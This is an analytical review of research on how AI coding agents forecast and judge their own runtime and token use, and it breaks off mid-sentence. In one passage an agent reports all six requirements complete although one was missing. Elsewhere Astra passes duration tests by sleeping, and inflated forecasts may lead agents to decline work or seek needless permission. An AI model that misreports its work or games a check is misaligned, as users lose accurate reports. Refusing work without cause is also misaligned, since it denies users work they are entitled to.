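Two studies of budgets seem to contradict the finding that agents overestimate their runtime. One of them, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether five models could predict how much of a budget they would still need. In the comments on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, its author says that *BAGEN* reached the opposite conclusion. The errors were in the opposite direction, but the two projects measured different things.

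Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs of models on a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, real software issues and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own runs up to a certain turn, with a summary of what it had used so far, and asked for a range for the remaining budget. The model could also answer that finishing was impossible. Across all 20 combinations of model and environment, estimates that were too low outnumbered those that were too high. On the software issues, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model.

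The budget was a number of tokens in three of the environments. In the warehouse environment, it was money, storage space and time, with time counted in simulated weeks. None of the estimates were of the model's own runtime.

When the models gave their estimates doesn't explain the different direction. In a pilot on the puzzle and the search task, Lin and colleagues asked for a single estimate at the start, as in the runtime studies, and the models still guessed too low more often than too high. On software issues, Bai and colleagues found that every model they tested underestimated its token use before starting, and that the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

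An agent can underestimate how many tokens it will generate and still overestimate how long a task will take if it underestimates its speed by a larger factor. Suppose it expects to generate 20,000 tokens but generates 40,000, and expects each to take six times as long as it does. Ignoring time spent on tools, its forecast will be three times the actual time. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* says that agents tend to underestimate their generation speed. But agents may not calculate their time forecasts from tokens and speed, and nobody seems to have asked the same agents to forecast all three for the same tasks.

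Most of the tokens in Bai and colleagues' study were input, because the harness resent the whole conversation to the model at every step. The models predicted input tokens less accurately than output tokens. With caching, however, the repeated input adds little to the runtime, so an agent could be badly wrong about its total tokens and still forecast its runtime reasonably well.

There may be better ways to set budgets than asking the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows that a probe that takes little compute can predict how many tokens a new coding task will use. A similar probe might work for runtime if it accounted for serving speed and the time spent on tools.

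### Do long forecasts change what agents do?

Bad forecasts would matter more if agents acted on them. There is very little evidence that they do, but it is plausible, especially since users mostly see the inflated timelines at the planning stage, when an agent decides how much to take on. An agent that expects a job to take two weeks might decline it, make a quick patch instead, or split the work into phases and ask for permission before each one. If the job would have taken ten minutes, the user loses time answering unnecessary questions or gets a worse result.

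Claude Code's instructions hint that Anthropic has seen related problems. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy that a user captured in December 2025, tells the model to plan without timelines and never suggest that something "will take 2-3 weeks". *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy from early 2026, extends this rule to predictions about the model's own work, and separately tells the model to let the user judge whether a task is too large to attempt. Neither copy gives a reason for these instructions. A model could be reluctant to take on large tasks without having forecast how long they would take. The rule against mentioning timelines keeps bad forecasts out of the plan, but the model could still rely on one.

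subaud's test comes closer to measuring an effect on the work. The urgent prompt told agents that a customer demo was the next morning and that the program had to ship that day. A second AI agent reviewed the programs without knowing which prompt had produced them, and found more serious bugs in all the urgent versions. One left out a required feature, although the agent that wrote it reported that all six requirements were complete.

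subaud connects this to the bad estimates, arguing that Claude can't tell whether a deadline is tight. But the agents estimated 25 to 35 minutes for these jobs and had until the end of the day. Even their inflated forecasts left them plenty of time, so a forecast can't have been the reason to cut corners. On the second run, the agents with the urgent prompt actually worked longer than the others on all three programs. The urgent tone is a more likely cause.

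The early ProgramBench study gives some evidence that forecasts don't strongly affect how long a model works. GPT-5.5 had to print a forecast before starting. Its forecasts averaged 72 minutes, but its longest run lasted only 38 minutes. It might have stopped even sooner without a forecast.

Budget estimates raise the opposite concern, that agents persist with hopeless work. In the failed runs that Lin and colleagues studied, models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. If the agents had stopped the first time they rated a task as impossible, they would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and their success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures are calculated from recorded runs, and the agents gave their estimates afterwards, so they could not act on them.

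A researcher could test this directly by giving agents the same large task and changing only how long they believe it will take. The researcher would tell some agents in the prompt that similar tasks take them ten minutes, and tell others that they take two weeks, then count how often each group declined the task, did less than the user asked or stopped to request permission.

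## Whose time does the model state, its own or a person's?

An agent that forecasts 30 minutes for a 10-minute job may be misjudging its own speed, or it may be giving a reasonable estimate for a person. When a question says who will do the work, current models give clearly different estimates for themselves and for people. Their estimates for themselves are still mostly too long, and the timelines they put into plans often look like timelines for a person.

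### Naming the worker

In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". They asked a single text-only question in each of 4,100 fresh sessions, so a model estimating its own time could not compare it with an earlier estimate for a person.

Fable's estimates for a person were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small changes in wording had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by a factor of 1.11 for Fable and 1.07 for Sol. Asking about "a human expert" instead of "a skilled human professional" changed them by about 3%.

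Fable and Sol gave similar time estimates for "you" and "a frontier AI agent", though their estimates for "you" were slightly shorter. Both evidently interpreted "you" as an AI system. This partly addresses the concern that "you" might have meant anyone in Garikaparthi's study, although the older models tested there may have interpreted it differently.

When the models explained the estimates of their own time, however, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. Their explanations of the estimates for a person occasionally named the individual who had first done the work. These explanations alone don't show that the models ignored the difference between themselves and a person, because a model's stated reason for a number needn't describe how it arrived at that number.

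#### The gap depends on the task

Both models predicted that they would be roughly ten times faster than a person on long tasks, but no faster on short ones. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, both predicted that people would be faster. These predictions may well be right, because an agent often has to process a new screenshot and generate a command for a step that takes a person one click. The variation across tasks also shows that the models don't simply divide a human duration by a fixed number.

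The most extreme case was a task to rebuild LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, which is about two years of full-time work. Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a person. The models may have based the human figures more on what they know about the original project than on how long a rebuild would take. Sol's estimate of four hours for itself was probably much too long, since it usually stopped after about half an hour on tasks of this kind.

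The result for short tasks is harder to interpret. If the models answered in whole minutes, their estimates could show little advantage over a person on a two-minute task. But Fable 5.1 later answered some difficult exam questions in about half a minute, so agents can be very fast on short tasks too.

### Between the model's time and a person's

Fable and Sol give different estimates for "you" and for "a skilled human professional", except perhaps on short tasks. A model that always answered as if it were a person would give the same estimate for both, so these two are not simply answering as humans. Their estimates of their own times are still wrong.

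Sol's forecasts for the 222 tasks were about three times its natural runtime on average. If its estimates for people are three times as long as its forecasts, then for a job that takes Sol 10 minutes, it would forecast 30 minutes for itself and estimate 90 for a person. The forecast would be halfway between Sol's actual time and its estimate for a person on a logarithmic scale. This example is only approximate because the two averages come from different studies.

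A model could produce such a forecast by starting from the human duration and shortening it too little. The short tasks are consistent with this explanation, because the models predicted no speed advantage over a person on them and their forecasts were also furthest above the actual times. But the explanation assumes that the 90 minutes is about right for a person, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't test.

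### How well do models estimate human time?

Garikaparthi writes that when a model answers, it has information about how long tasks take people but not about its own speed. Three other studies have tested whether models have this information about people, with mixed results.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) has the best data because it includes recorded working times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the duration of 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects. The projects' developers had recorded both their estimates and the time they spent.

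| Estimates by | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on logarithmic scales |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude came close to the developers' rank correlation even though it was given only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and overall it was more likely than the developers to overestimate. Giving it ten example tasks with their true durations made little difference.

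Anthropic also tested whether Claude's estimates change with the description of the worker, for example from an "employee with appropriate skills" to a competent "human worker". Across 1,800 conversations, estimates from different versions of the prompt had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on logarithmic scales. Claude's estimates of how long people take are therefore stable across these wordings, though they could still be wrong.

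That stability limits a statistical problem in the wording experiment. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko grouped tasks by the human estimate, then compared that same estimate with the model's estimate for itself. A human estimate that is too long by chance moves the task into a longer group and makes the model's advantage look bigger, so the advantage would seem to grow with task length even if it didn't. But if repeated estimates have a correlation of 0.9, chance would change the ratio between the human and model estimates only about twofold from one-minute to 1,000-minute tasks, which can't account for most of a tenfold advantage.

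#### Tests on other benchmarks

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) developed a way to infer how long a task takes people by looking at which models succeed at it. For comparison, they asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times directly. In each prompt, they gave the full task description and examples of durations for easier and harder tasks, and asked how many minutes an expert would need.

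For software issues from SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues compared the models' answers with four human-annotated categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The estimates were too close together and didn't separate the longer categories well. On Cybench, a set of competition hacking challenges, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

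The human times in the Cybench comparison come from whoever solved each challenge first, and a typical expert would have taken longer. Some of the models' apparent overestimate may therefore be a fair answer to the question they received.

METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, used GPT-5 to estimate how long its staff's work with Claude Code would have taken without AI. METR gave GPT-5 compressed transcripts of finished sessions, including the code changes, and compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members made 26 of these for their own sessions, and a fifth made the other eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions.

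GPT-5 was typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and the correlation on logarithmic scales was 0.83. METR notes that this is higher than the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's study, but that study compared the developers' estimates with recorded times, while METR compared GPT-5's with people's guesses about work they hadn't done by hand. GPT-5 also saw the completed work, which makes estimating much easier.

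Most of GPT-5's estimates were longer than the human ones. METR suggests several reasons, including that staff members are faster than a generic engineer at the tasks they specialize in, and that GPT-5 counted some work as successful when the user had quietly given up on it. Neither reason involves GPT-5 misjudging how fast people work.

#### What this means for the gap

In all three studies, models overestimated human time on at least some tasks. None of the studies tested Fable 5 or Sol. If Sol makes similar errors, its forecasts of its own time look different from its forecasts of human time. The table continues the example of the ten-minute job.

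| | Human estimate is correct | Human estimate is twice too long |
|---|---|---|
| Sol's actual time | 10 min | 10 min |
| Sol's forecast for itself | 30 min | 30 min |
| Sol's estimate for a person | 90 min | 90 min |
| Person's actual time | 90 min | 45 min |
| Sol's true advantage | 9 times | 4.5 times |

In both columns, Sol's forecast for itself is a third of its forecast for a person. In the second column, its forecast for itself is much closer to the person's actual time than to its own actual time. But Sol also overestimates the person's time, so the error may partly reflect a general tendency to give long estimates.

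To tell these cases apart, a study would need to measure how long people and agents take on the same tasks and collect the agent's estimates of both times.

### Who does the work in a plan?

Agents rarely write plans that specify who will do the work. "This will take three weeks" could refer to the agent's own running time, the time a developer would need working alone, or the time a team would need if it also had to review and test the result.

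A Replit user's post, *Clever tactic to make us feel Replit is cheap*, quotes a plan with ten phases and a total of 35 to 50 working days, or 7 to 10 weeks. The user suspected that the timeline was meant to make a hired developer look expensive. A simpler explanation is that the agent copied the form of an ordinary project plan. The estimate seems to be of a person's time, because it counts five working days to a week and an agent doesn't take weekends off.

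The blog post *coding agents sense of time* describes a typical case in which Claude Code plans a feature in three phases totaling three to four weeks, then finishes in eleven minutes. At 40 hours a week, the estimate is about 650 to 870 times too long. The post also cites a phase that Claude estimated would take 6 to 8 hours of coding. Claude finished it in about ten minutes, so that estimate was roughly 36 to 48 times too long.

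These errors are far larger than the average errors in direct forecasts, where the three agents were off by factors of 1.3 to 3. Some gap is expected, because the tasks differ and people are more likely to write about absurd cases. But if an agent expects to be several times faster than a person when asked about "you", the weeks in its plans are probably an estimate of a person's time. Its answers to direct questions are probably poor estimates of its own time.

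The Replit agent in *Implementation timeline accuracy*, which revised its timeline after a user called it an AI developer, fits this reading. The agent said it had been estimating for a human, but this is weak evidence because the user had just suggested that explanation. The change in its estimate is stronger evidence, since the revised figure was off by only about a factor of two.

In Anthropic's test with software tasks, the prompt gave Claude a task and asked for a number of hours, without saying who would do the work. Claude's answers correlated moderately with human times, so it may treat a person as the default worker for a software task. But the prompt's format examples were 0.3, 1.6 and 15 hours, which would have pushed any model toward a human scale.

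#### The user's own time

Users often want to know how much of their own time a job will take. Anthropic's study also estimates this. In one example, users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum development tasks that Claude estimated would take a person 4.5 hours without AI. Those 11 minutes include the time users spent typing, reading and thinking, so they aren't Claude's running time.

The user's time can be much shorter than the agent's. METR measured the user's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which a staff member typed at least one message. If someone starts a three-hour agent run with one message and sends no others, the run counts as ten minutes of the user's time.

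*Claude Code System Prompt* avoids these confusions with an instruction to leave durations out of plans. A plan could instead include durations and specify who will do the work in each case, as in "about ten minutes for me to write, and perhaps a day for your team to review".

### Why are the forecasts still too long?

#### Human durations in the training text

The most common explanation is that models learn durations from text by and about people. *coding agents sense of time* argues that blog posts, project records and textbooks describe how long people take to write software, and that Claude repeats those durations without converting them to its own speed.

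This explains timelines in working weeks very well. It explains direct forecasts only if the models partly convert the durations, since Fable and Sol give shorter times for themselves than for people. It also doesn't easily explain why models overestimate the time people take. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, so a model that had only absorbed their estimates should give times for people that are too short. Reports of how long projects really took could make the model's estimates longer, as could contractors' padded quotes.

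The blog post adds that telling a model it is fast can't fix the problem, because the model has no experience of its own speed. That seems too pessimistic, because a model could use a figure for its speed without having experienced that speed.

The post suggests a more specific instruction, that a task a person would estimate at one week takes the agent about ten minutes. For a 40-hour week, that is a ratio of 240 to 1. Applying this ratio might improve a three-week timeline, but it would make the forecast far too short for a desktop task where the agent is slower than a person.

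#### Text about earlier models

A model's training text can't include reports of the finished model in use, so whatever it has learned about AI agents comes from earlier ones. If those agents were slower, the model's forecasts for itself might be out of date. Fable and Sol gave similar estimates for themselves and for "a frontier AI agent", as one would expect if both estimates came from the same general knowledge of agents. They also rated agents poorly on desktop tasks, which might reflect reports of clumsy earlier systems.

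But old information can also make forecasts too short. An earlier agent may have generated text more slowly and still finished sooner, because it gave up earlier or checked less. In the ProgramBench studies, GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, while the newer Sol usually worked for about 30. Someone who relied on GPT-5.5's times would have underestimated Sol's. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest testing whether agents forecast better when they know their own generation speed, which would show how much of the error comes from misjudging that speed.

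#### Time for tools

An agent might also allow too much time for installing software, running tests or loading pages. Some caution is reasonable because these delays are hard to predict from a task description.

Tools can't be the main cause, though. GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated the time for single replies, which involved no tools. Agents also overestimate short tasks the most, and many of those are exam questions that don't require installing anything or running tests.

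#### Caution

A model may give long estimates because users mind a late result more than an early one. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people could well give a lower rating to an estimate that proves too short than to one that proves too long. This would help explain why models give long estimates for people's work as well as their own.

Caution explains other results less well. Running out of budget is as much a problem as missing a deadline, so a cautious agent should also overestimate the tokens it will need. But in both studies of budgets, the models mostly underestimated their token use. GPT-4o also overestimated the time for replies it had already finished, when there was no deadline left to miss.

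## Can a model tell how long it took, and does a clock help?

If an agent's transcript contains timestamps, the agent can usually estimate how long it took, sometimes to within a few percent. Without them, its estimate is often off by a factor of two or more. A clock also lets some agents work for a set time. It helps much less when agents predict how long a task will take, because it doesn't show how much work remains.

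### Working out the time from the text

After finishing a task, a model has the text it wrote, which it didn't have when it made a forecast. Even without a clock, it could estimate the elapsed time as

$$\hat{T} = \frac{N}{\hat{r}} + \hat{T}_{\text{tools}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens it generated, including reasoning tokens, $\hat{r}$ is the decode rate it assumes and $\hat{T}_{\text{tools}}$ is an allowance for tools and other delays. Suppose a model wrote 12,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second and used no tools. The true time is 150 seconds. If the model counts its tokens correctly but assumes 20 tokens a second, it will answer ten minutes, which is four times too long.

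A model can't tell from the text how fast it was generated. GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 222 seconds to generate those 12,000 tokens at its standard speed and 16 seconds at the top speed OpenAI claims for Ultrafast. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so a model that knows only one of these speeds will badly misjudge the time when the service uses the other.

### The token-time hypothesis

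Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to test what they call the token-time hypothesis, the idea that models treat tokens as units of time and infer elapsed time from the length of a text. In the first, models had to choose which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate, and they did well when told in the prompt that the speed was constant.

Wang and colleagues also ran versions without that assumption, in which they gave the start and end time of each reply. In one version, the longer reply took longer, as usual. In another, they changed the timestamps so that the longer reply took less time, as it might on a faster service. In a third, they also gave the correct token counts. The timestamps always determined the right answer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

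| Model | Longer reply took longer | Longer reply took less time | Same, with token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 48% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 97% | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The last two, the only reasoning models, were almost always right. The other four often chose the longer reply even when the timestamps showed it had finished sooner, and the token counts made this worse. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 74% to 40%, although the counts were accurate and the prompt still contained everything it needed.

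Current leading models also reason before answering, so they would probably handle this test well, but only with the timestamps. Without them, even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell that a long reply had come from an unusually fast service.

Models also seem to judge how much time has passed in a conversation by its length. The agents that Cheng and colleagues tested fetched fresh information more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps before the last question were similar. The number of messages is a poor guide to whether a stock price is out of date, because a long conversation can take five minutes and a short one can stretch over three days.

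#### Answering faster when time is short

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the same six models 2,017 questions on everyday knowledge, mathematics and science, with and without a sentence saying the user was in a hurry. With that sentence, the models used fewer tokens in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The average reduction was 10.6% on the everyday questions, 8.4% on mathematics and 5.5% on the hardest science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy.

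The paper calls this "temporal empathy", but its appendix suggests a simpler explanation. People often use "quick" and "brief" in similar ways, so a model may have learned to give a shorter answer when someone asks for a quick one, without connecting tokens to seconds. The reductions are also small given how much of a hurry the user is in.

The third experiment was a game in which a model had to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it exploded. The model started with 300 simulated seconds and lost them at a fixed rate as it reasoned, for example five seconds for every 500 tokens. The prompt showed the remaining time at each step.

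Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B shortened their reasoning as time ran out, while Qwen-2.5-72B's reasoning was short from the start and hardly changed. The DeepSeek model cut its reasoning sharply after the first step, but it did the same in a version with no time limit, so the countdown can't be the whole reason.

These results show that some models respond to a countdown, but not that they can keep track of time themselves, since the prompt displayed it. During the game, the models could have estimated their speed by comparing how much they had written with how far the countdown had fallen. In real use, a model with two timestamps could make the same calculation. If 8,000 tokens lie between timestamps 100 seconds apart, and no tools ran in between, the speed is 80 tokens a second.

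### How agents estimate a finished run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how many minutes a task had taken after they finished it, using 23 AgentTime tasks. Ten were research reproductions from CORE-Bench, ten were difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, and three were command-line tasks from TUA-Bench. They collected two answers in each of five conditions and compared the answers with the total session time.

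| Condition | What the agent could see | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Its finished session | Usual tools and an elapsed-time tool |
| Native | Its finished session | Usual tools |
| Context-only | Its finished session | None |
| Replay | A rebuilt transcript with its reasoning | None |
| Scrubbed | A rebuilt transcript without time cues or its encrypted reasoning | None |

With the elapsed-time tool, the agents were almost exactly right. They did nearly as well in the next three conditions, because the transcripts still contained timings. Sol's deviation was 1.07 (a typical miss of about 40 seconds on a ten-minute run) before the researchers removed the time cues, and 5.38 afterward.

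Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both ended with a deviation of about 2.6. According to the paper, this was 1.9 times Fable's earlier deviation and 2.5 times Astra's, so the earlier deviations were about 1.4 and 1.05. It is unclear why Fable was less accurate than the others when it could see the timings.

The agents also differed in how often they gave an estimate when first asked. In the scrubbed condition, where all times had been removed from the transcript, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies, and the researchers had to ask again for its best estimate. Fable gave no number in 8 first replies, and Sol always gave one. Declining to estimate is sensible when the times are missing, but the deviation measures only the numbers that agents eventually gave.

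#### What else did scrubbing remove?

Scrubbing removed the agents' encrypted reasoning as well as the time cues. Without that reasoning, an agent can't judge how many tokens it generated. This matters most for exam questions, where an agent may think for minutes and then reply with a single letter. The larger errors therefore don't measure the effect of timestamps alone. A sixth condition that removed only the time cues would separate the two effects.

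Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from the GPQA questions. Without them, the scrubbed deviations were 1.7 for Sol, 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra. The overall figures imply that on the GPQA questions Sol missed by a factor of about 24, Fable by about 4 and Astra by about 6.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of these runs. Its introduction attributes most of the error to short questions where agents had padded their runs to a requested time, but its description of the experiment classifies all 23 runs as natural runs with no requested duration. The appendix on the experiment doesn't resolve the conflict.

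The size of Sol's error suggests that at least some of the runs were probably padded on request. If Sol had spent 20 minutes on a question because it was asked to, an error by a factor of 24 would mean it estimated 50 seconds, which is a natural guess for a transcript containing a question and a short answer. If it had answered freely in half a minute, the same error would mean an estimate of twelve minutes or about one second, which seems less likely. The published run data would be needed to confirm this.

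If they were padded, Sol's 5.38 shows very little about its ability to estimate time. An agent can wait 19 minutes without writing anything, and nobody could work out the length of that wait from a transcript without timestamps. The figures without GPQA are therefore safer to use, although they come from only 13 tasks.

Even those figures don't prove that the agents worked out the time from what they had written. Ten of the 13 tasks come from the same benchmark, and an agent might get within a factor of two by estimating how long such tasks usually take. A compression exponent for these estimates would help show whether they depend on the particular run.

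#### Longer transcripts and longer runs

In an earlier study with 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the agents' estimates with a simple measure, the number of visible events in the transcript. Both figures below are correlations with actual runtime on logarithmic scales.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visible events | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Agent's estimate after the run | 0.86 | 0.48 |

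In both harnesses, counting events did slightly better than asking the agent. This fits the idea that agents judge time by the amount of text, but doesn't prove it. Transcript length and timestamps both increase as a run goes on, so agents could have reached similar answers by reading the timestamps.

The number of events is also only good for ranking runs by duration. Converting 300 events into minutes requires knowing how long an event usually takes, which depends on the model, the harness and the service. The weaker correlation in Codex suggests that the same number of events can take quite different amounts of time there.

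### Working for a set time

Following a requested duration is a different skill from estimating one. In their largest experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended each prompt by telling the agent to work on the task for a full 5 minutes, 20 minutes or some other period. Each agent attempted each task at three requested durations, in separate sessions. Claude Code and Codex let agents check the time, and the researchers provided a clock for the exam questions.

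| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Deviation from the requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Deviation of forecasts | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Astra was by far the best at working for the requested time, with a deviation of 1.18, but its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Fable had the best forecasts of the three but was the worst at working for the requested time.

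Access to a clock explains why Astra is so much better at working for a set time than at forecasting how long a task will take. To work for 20 minutes, an agent only has to check the time after each step and stop when 20 minutes have passed. It doesn't need to know its decode rate or how long the task should take. A forecast requires both, and a clock can't help correct it until the work is under way.

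This method is more precise when the agent's steps are shorter. If an agent stops after the first step that takes it past the requested time, it can overshoot by up to the length of that step. When Astra ran in Claude Code through OpenRouter, its steps typically took 25 seconds. A step that long could add up to 33% to a 75-second request but only about 2% to a 20-minute one. In those runs, Astra was more than 5% late on all 32 of the shortest requests, 30 of the 33 medium ones and 10 of the 33 longest.

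#### When the agent checks too late

Fable also had access to a clock, but it often did most of its thinking before checking the time. In one run, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked it to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes, then checked the time "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It answered 15 minutes after the run started.

Fable started counting the requested 75 seconds at its first clock reading, when it had already been thinking for ten minutes, eight times as long as the user wanted. It typically generated roughly 80 tokens a second, so ten minutes of thinking is about 48,000 tokens. Even a rough estimate of its own speed should have been enough for Fable to work out that 75 seconds had long passed. A timestamp on the user's message would also have helped, because Fable could have compared it with the clock.

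This was an extreme case, on a question the researchers picked because Fable had missed a time request on it before. But Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, where it typically used only 0.3 times the requested time. It followed time requests no better in Codex, so Claude Code can't be the main reason for the misses.

Stopping early can be reasonable. On another exam question, Fable worked for about half a minute whether the request was for 5 minutes or 20, while Astra took 5.2 and 20.2 minutes. Most users would prefer the half-minute answer if it was correct. Fable followed requests better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 when asked for 40, and 61 when asked for 150.

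Finishing on time also doesn't show that an agent used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of Astra's on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11 of 49 runs, Astra was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was checking earlier work, which may have been useful, and in 14 it had put itself to sleep after apparently finishing. A clock makes waiting easy, so an agent can score well on duration-following partly by doing nothing for a while in some runs.

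### What could make the estimates better?

The simplest way to tell an agent how long a finished task took is to have the harness measure the time and give it to the agent. The oracle condition shows this works. Agents with timestamps in their transcripts also do well without a special tool, if the first timestamp is from the start of the task.

A clock can also improve a forecast once the work has begun. If an agent has completed a share $p$ of the work after time $t$, and the rest goes at the same pace, the remaining time is

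$$T_{\text{left}} = t \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

An agent that is halfway through a task after ten minutes should expect to need ten more. If it thinks it is halfway but has done only 30% of the work, it will need about 23 more minutes.

Agents may well misjudge how much of a task is left. In the early ProgramBench experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own finished programs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated theirs by 20 percentage points on average, while Opus 5 usually underrated its programs by more than 10 points. These scores measured quality rather than progress, but an agent that misjudges how much of a program works will probably also misjudge how much is left to do.

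#### Timestamps and training

A model that can see the time won't necessarily use it. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models on about 3,000 cases in which people clearly agreed on whether an agent should fetch fresh information. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with them.

Difficulty subtracting one timestamp from another doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the prompt stated how much time had passed, most models did no better, and the rest gained only one to four points. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. When given timestamps, most models fetched information more often, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have.

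Cheng and colleagues then tried several remedies. Reminding models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but made little difference to most others.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion weights, on pairs of actions, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The models had to favor the preferred action by a wider margin when people agreed more strongly. All five improved greatly on kinds of situations that weren't in the training data, though the paper plots these gains without stating the numbers.

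These cases concern time between messages rather than a model's own runtime, but they suggest that a model can learn to use a timestamp it would otherwise ignore, at least when the new situations resemble those in training. The add-on that Siavoshian and colleagues trained was less successful. It used elapsed seconds well on the kinds of problem it had seen, but it chose the right action only 51% of the time on a new kind, which involved usage quotas that reset after a certain time. They recommend ordinary code for simple checks such as whether a stored result has expired. Ordinary code also makes sense for measuring runtime, which only requires subtracting the start time from the end time.

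*Timely Machine* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models for wall-clock time more directly. As Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe it, the paper studies reasoning and tool use under budgets of a few seconds and rewards models for using the whole budget. That could teach a model to pace itself, but it could also teach it to fill time, so a fair test would check whether the extra seconds improve the answers. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents learn to follow instructions about duration when their training emphasizes them, but their experiments don't test this.

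#### Records of earlier runs

A harness could also record how long each kind of task takes and use the record for forecasts, as Garikaparthi recommends. This might have helped in the early ProgramBench study, where GPT-5.5's runs lasted from 5 to 38 minutes and averaged 17.5, but its forecasts averaged 72. If the harness had forecast 17.5 minutes every time, it would never have been off by more than a factor of 3.5, while GPT-5.5's average forecast was off by more than that.

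This comparison slightly favors the record, because the average comes from the same runs it is used to predict. A record would also have helped much less with Opus 4.8, whose runtimes varied widely around an average close to its usual forecast. To be useful for that model, the record would need finer categories, or would have to be combined with the agent's judgment of which programs are harder. It would also become outdated whenever the provider changed the model or its speed.

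#### Telling the agent not to estimate

Developers can also avoid the problem by telling the agent not to give estimates, as Anthropic did in the copies of Claude Code's instructions that users captured. This is reasonable if the estimates are mostly wrong, because users then won't plan around a bad one. But even an estimate that is off by a factor of two would help a user decide whether to wait or go to lunch. If the harness kept a record of past runs, it could display an estimate based on those runs instead of relying on the model.

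### Can models predict how much they will write?

After a task, the transcript shows the model how much it wrote, provided that it includes the reasoning. Before the task, the model has to predict that length as well as its speed. If no time goes to tools, the error in a forecast is the product of the two errors:

$$\frac{\hat{T}}{T} = \frac{\hat{N}}{N} \times \frac{r}{\hat{r}}$$

where the hats mark the model's estimates. Suppose its length estimates are typically off by a factor of 2 and its speed estimates by a factor of 1.5, with no tendency in either direction and no connection between the two. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts will be off by a typical factor of about 2.2. Telling the model its exact speed would reduce this only to 2, because the uncertainty about length would remain.

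Giving a model its correct speed would help much more if its errors always went in the same direction. Sol's forecasts are about three times too long on average. If that bias came entirely from using a speed estimate that was a third of the real speed, supplying the correct speed would remove it.

The models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their token use on software issues, though their estimates were better for output tokens, which affect runtime more than input tokens do. Still, an agent working on such an issue can't predict with certainty whether its first fix will pass the tests, and a failed attempt can double the amount it writes.

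Single replies should be easier to estimate, because the request often determines much of the length. A model asked for a 1,000-word essay can predict roughly how long the visible text will be, but it can't easily predict how long it will reason first. In the experiment on urgency, QwQ-32B without time pressure used about 790 tokens on an everyday question and 6,850 on a hard science question. A model that could distinguish these two kinds of question would have a useful first estimate of how many tokens it will use, though individual questions would still vary.

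Developers can also limit the length instead of asking the model to predict it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite several studies of how well models can control the length of their reasoning in tokens. If a model generates no more than 12,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, generation will take at most two and a half minutes. But the model may reach the limit before it has solved the problem.

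## Does a wrong answer show that a model does not know how it differs from a person?

If a model answers "about 40 hours" to a question about how long it would take to read a 500,000-word book, it's tempting to conclude that it doesn't know how it differs from a person. That conclusion rests on three premises:

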